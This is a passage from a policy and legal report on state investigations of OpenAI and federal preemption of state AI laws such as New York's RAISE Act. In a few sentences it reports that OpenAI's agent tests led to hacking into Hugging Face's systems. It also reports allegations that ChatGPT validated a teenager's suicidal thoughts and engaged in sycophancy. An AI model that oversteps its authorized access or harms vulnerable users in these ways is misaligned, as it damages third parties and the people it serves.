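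It is also unclear which states besides New York are leading the investigation. The New York Times named New York and Colorado among the leading states, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* instead names New York and California. California did not sign the December letter, so if it is helping to lead the investigation, the investigating states are not the same group that signed the letter.

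#### Pressure from the stock market and other cases

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering on June 8, four days before it received the subpoena. A company selling shares to the public has to tell investors about significant legal risks, so an investigation can hurt the company even before it produces findings. The Next Web expected that OpenAI would have to disclose this investigation in its prospectus.

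Florida had gone further than New York by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Its 83-page complaint treats ChatGPT as a defective product. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also criminally investigating ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told Condon that it had cooperated with law enforcement.

The New York-led investigation has no publicly known findings. The subpoena shows what the states wanted to examine but does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

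### The Hugging Face breach and the whistleblower appeal

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave attorneys general a different reason to investigate OpenAI. In August, fifteen states led by Iowa wrote to the company, telling it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. New York was not among the fifteen (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

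Alabama issued its own subpoena later that month. The state is investigating whether inadequate safeguards violated its consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Attorney General Steve Marshall accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight," an allegation the state is investigating. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has also served a subpoena, as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

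In September, James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. Her alert did not name a company or an investigation, according to the FingerLakes1.com staff report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The office named three laws that such reports might help it enforce: the RAISE Act; the SHIELD Act, a New York law that requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent data breaches; and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that James can enforce through Executive Law 63(12).

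The reference to hacking law suggests that the office had incidents like the Hugging Face breach in mind. Such a case would be difficult because the federal act generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and a developer could reply that it never intended its agents to break in. A worker's account of what managers knew beforehand could therefore matter a great deal.

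Tips could also help the office write better subpoenas by showing investigators which documents to request. Anonymity makes workers more willing to come forward, but it can make their claims harder to check. The office would still need documents or named witnesses to prove a case. Six days after the report on the appeal appeared, James led the letter asking Congress to regulate advanced AI.

### Whether the warnings changed company practice

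Critics can fairly object that warnings achieve little without a lawsuit, and Meta's conduct in August 2025 supports them. According to Global News, the company removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children from its rules after Reuters asked about them, before the attorneys general sent their letter. It then declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check the changes.

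Companies added protections for teenagers after the August letter, but they also faced other pressure. Two senators had demanded answers from Meta, as 404 Media reported, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI the day after the letter, alleging that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods of self-harm. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone does not separate its effect from that of the lawsuit and the press coverage.

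The changes OpenAI described in June 2026 also met only some of the December demands. Age prediction and parental tools help the company adapt conversations to younger users. Its statement did not mention independent audits, recall procedures, public incident logs or a separation between safety and revenue decisions. Those measures would give outsiders more control over the company or more information about it.

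Lawsuits over social media have produced larger results, though they took years. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined $381 million in cases against Meta and Google over harm to young users, according to The Next Web. Meta's August settlement with a group of states also required it to change its products. The December letter and the subpoena could help prepare similar cases against AI companies by putting them on notice and gathering evidence.

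Some of the letter's requests have also become law in New York. The child chatbot law, whose first draft appeared the month after the December letter, covers flattery, secrecy and self-harm. Once it takes effect in 2027, James will be able to seek penalties for conduct that in 2025 the attorneys general could only ask companies to stop.

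## New York's case for state authority, and the replies

When James released the November 2025 letter, she said every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations," Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Her case is strong against a ban like the one Congress considered in 2025, which would have displaced state laws without setting federal rules in their place. It is weaker against the bills that House members drafted in 2026, because those would impose federal duties on AI developers.

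### The gap that state laws fill

In May 2025 the attorneys general told Congress that a moratorium would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI." According to StateScoop, they also said that because of federal inaction, dealing with these risks had fallen to state legislatures by default, as it had with data privacy and social media. "Entirely" was an exaggeration, since federal consumer law would have stayed in force and general state fraud laws probably would have too, but the moratorium contained no new rules for AI companies.

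The best reply is that Congress now has a substitute to consider. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It is tougher than New York's RAISE Act in some respects. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that defy a suspension order face penalties of up to $10 million a day, while the RAISE Act's penalties are capped at $3 million per violation.

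Even so, the bill could override New York's publication requirement well before the federal one took effect. Its preemption section has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

### Complaints and speed

Attorneys general hear from consumers directly, and they argue that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption* says that the November 2025 coalition and California's Rob Bonta, who wrote separately, both stressed this flexibility. For example, the first draft of New York's child chatbot law appeared in January 2026, and Hochul signed the law in October, while the House and Senate were still deadlocked over online child safety.

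Fast lawmaking also produces laws that need rewriting. Colorado replaced its AI act before any court had ruled on it, and New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90% before the act took effect. A supporter of state authority could answer that both states corrected their own laws, and that New York did so within months.

Complaints are a poorer guide to catastrophic risk. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own technology was responsible, according to the Republican attorneys general's letter quoted by Connecticut Daily Intel. Consumer complaints would not have revealed the intrusion. The argument from complaints therefore supports state rules on chatbots much better than it supports rules on the most advanced models.

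### Consumer protection as state business

The White House accepts part of the states' claim to authority over consumer protection. In its March 2026 framework, it asks Congress to override "unduly burdensome" AI laws but preserve state powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

The dispute is over where consumer protection ends. States have long policed the promises companies make to customers, such as advertising a chatbot as safe for children. How a company trains and tests the model is closer to engineering, which supporters of preemption want federal regulators to oversee. Consumer protection and engineering are hard to separate when the training causes the harm, as the attorneys general alleged it did with sycophancy.

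Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in fields that states have long regulated. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act has such a clause, so whether it displaces a state law would depend on the clause's wording.

### Presidents, agencies and Congress

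James's coalitions are right that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. But in July 2026 the attorneys general told the FTC that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces state law, which understates agencies' power. An agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that stopped cities from setting their own technical standards for cable television signals.

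The states' better argument is that Congress has not given the FCC or the FTC that kind of power over AI. The FTC's proposal is also only a policy statement, which carries less legal weight than a regulation.

None of this restrains Congress. The coalitions have asked it not to preempt state AI laws, but they have not denied that it can.

### The case for one national rulebook

President Trump argued in November 2025 that state overregulation was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine," as JURIST reported. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also want national standards. A practical argument for such standards is that a developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there.

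That is a reason for Congress to act, but courts do not usually strike down state laws just because they affect a national market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate is based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

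It is mostly a growth forecast, so it does not measure what companies spend to comply with state laws. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but many of those laws may not apply to a particular company.

Developers of the most advanced models face a smaller patchwork of state laws than "fifty states" implies. Trahan's office listed California's, New York's and Illinois's as the leading state safety laws that an earlier version of her proposal would take over (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). New York had already amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. A company can also send similar incident reports to several states without retraining its model. The patchwork argument is stronger where states make conflicting demands on the product itself.

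### Preemption in exchange for child safety

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped link the argument about state authority to child safety. During the 2025 moratorium debate, she co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then opposed it. She said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and an online privacy framework, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

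Her own proposal in March 2026 followed that logic. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as combining "one federal rulebook for AI" with safeguards for minors, rules for companion chatbots and a duty of care for developers. A summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn says it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This preemption would cover much of the RAISE Act.

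In June, according to Tech Times, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a similar trade with Congress. The administration would support KOSA and other technology priorities in return for preemption of some state AI laws, and Blackburn was leading the talks. The negotiators had not published bill text or defined which laws would be preempted.

The trade would be awkward for James, who wanted the Senate's KOSA but not preemption. Without a text, nobody could tell whether New York would lose only the RAISE Act in exchange for KOSA, or her powers over chatbots as well.

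### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published a separate proposal on June 4, 2026, a discussion draft of 269 pages called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have:

- preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years;
- required large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents;
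- given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The center's budget at the time was $15 million, according to Trahan's office.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labor, civil society and industry groups also opposed it, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

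The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. It limits preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. But its preemption clause has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

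The bill would let James and other state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals from the federal government. New York's own law, the RAISE Act, does not guarantee that she will receive incident reports, because the state's AI office, DIGIT, can decide not to forward them.

### National dangers and state enforcement

Two positions in the September 2026 letter seem to conflict. If the dangers are national, as the attorneys general wrote, they call for a national law. New York cannot negotiate with China, and a developer in California could endanger New Yorkers whatever New York does. Yet the attorneys general also insisted that Congress leave state laws in place and let states enforce the federal one.

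Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison made the comparison that most weakens the case for state authority. In his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), he said the government regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin and should do the same for AI. But federal law leaves states little room to set their own safety standards for aircraft, and it displaces many state rules on over-the-counter drugs. Both examples suggest that Congress might reasonably want a single rule for AI.

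The two demands are still compatible. A national danger is a reason for a rule that covers every state, but the federal rule need not also be the maximum. Floor preemption would give residents of states without AI laws some protection and let New York go further. A group of advocacy organizations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for this arrangement a week before James's letter.

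A floor could fail in several ways:

- Companies could still face many different state rules above the federal minimum, so it might not solve the problem they complain about.
- Someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective or merely different, and that could mean years of litigation.
- A state rule could meet the "more protective" test and still obstruct the federal scheme, for example by requiring a company to publish details that federal regulators want kept secret.

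Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, suggested another solution in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, written while Trump's executive order was still a draft. He said the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, but he opposed broad preemption until such a framework existed. Colorado nevertheless signed the September 2026 letter, which ruled out preemption.

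Weiser's version would address the industry's complaint about differing rules while keeping many enforcers. James would lose the ability to enforce stricter New York rules, but she could sue under the federal ones, which matters if a future administration is reluctant to enforce them. The coalition's position also protects state lawmaking, and the case for doing so depends on whether Congress would set a strong standard and keep it up to date.

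### Two New York powers under three federal texts

The practical effect of each proposal is easiest to see by applying it to the Attorney General's June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI, which rests on the office's general investigative authority, and to the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

| Federal text | OpenAI subpoena | RAISE Act incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Probably survives | Unenforceable for ten years |
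| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b), as introduced | Very likely survives | Probably blocked |
| Trahan's floor version, November 2026 | Very likely survives if the savings clauses remain | Uncertain |

#### The 2025 moratorium

Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* described a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "regulating AI models, AI systems, or automated decision systems." The RAISE Act regulates AI models, so James could not have enforced its reporting duty until 2035. The Senate's version instead made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding, so New York might have kept its law by giving up the money.

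It is less certain whether the moratorium would have blocked the subpoena. Kelley Drye read the House draft as sparing general laws such as New York's fraud statutes. Opponents of the moratorium disagreed, and an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website argued that the clause meant to preserve such laws "does not save any state or local laws." Kelley Drye's reading is more natural, because a law against fraud does not single out AI. But OpenAI could have used the opponents' reading to ask a judge to quash the subpoena, and even a losing challenge would have caused delay.

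#### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a covered subject. One covered subject is a developer's reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" to any state, which clearly includes the RAISE Act's reporting duty.

Whether New York's older duty would survive then depends on the word "new," which the bill does not define. The duty would survive if "new" means obligations that states create after the federal act passes, but it would be preempted if the word means obligations beyond those in federal law. The second reading is more likely because the clause covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors said their June draft would "federalize" the RAISE Act.

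The savings clauses in Section 9(c) would not help the reporting duty. They preserve:

- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- state regulation of the use or deployment of AI, provided it puts no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI;
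- rules on state governments' own use of AI.

The subpoena is in a much better position. The first clause covers the general fraud statutes behind it, and the third covers questions about children. The third clause would probably also save New York's child chatbot law.

OpenAI could argue that a subpoena addressed to it is an order that "targets" a developer, but that argument is weak because enforcing any general law means acting against a particular company. OpenAI could also object to questions about training and sycophancy, but the bill's disclosure rules concern catastrophic risks such as mass deaths, not sycophancy. A harder dispute might arise later if New York won a case and asked a judge to order changes to how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

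#### The floor version

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace Section 9(b) with "floor preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast. The subpoena should be safe if the new text keeps the savings clauses.

The reporting duty is harder to judge, because New York's law could be stricter on timing and weaker on scope. The FRONTIER Act as introduced treats unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, while New York's RAISE Act counts theft of the weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A judge who compared the two reporting schemes as a whole might therefore find New York's less protective, but one who compared them provision by provision might keep New York's 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer.

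The two measures also cover different companies. New York's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill, as introduced, counts a developer as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI development spending over that period would count as large only under New York's law.

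New York could improve its chances by widening its definition of an incident to match the federal one while keeping its own deadline. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by stating how courts should compare the laws or listing the state duties that survive.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The June talks had not produced a preemption statute by the end of November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it. When Trahan released the summary of her revision, she promised the full text, according to Targeted News Service, but she had not published it by November 29.

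If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill dies and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which may be more willing to accept a floor than the original clause. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate and go to a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, so New York's reporting duty will probably be in force when Congress next votes on overriding it.
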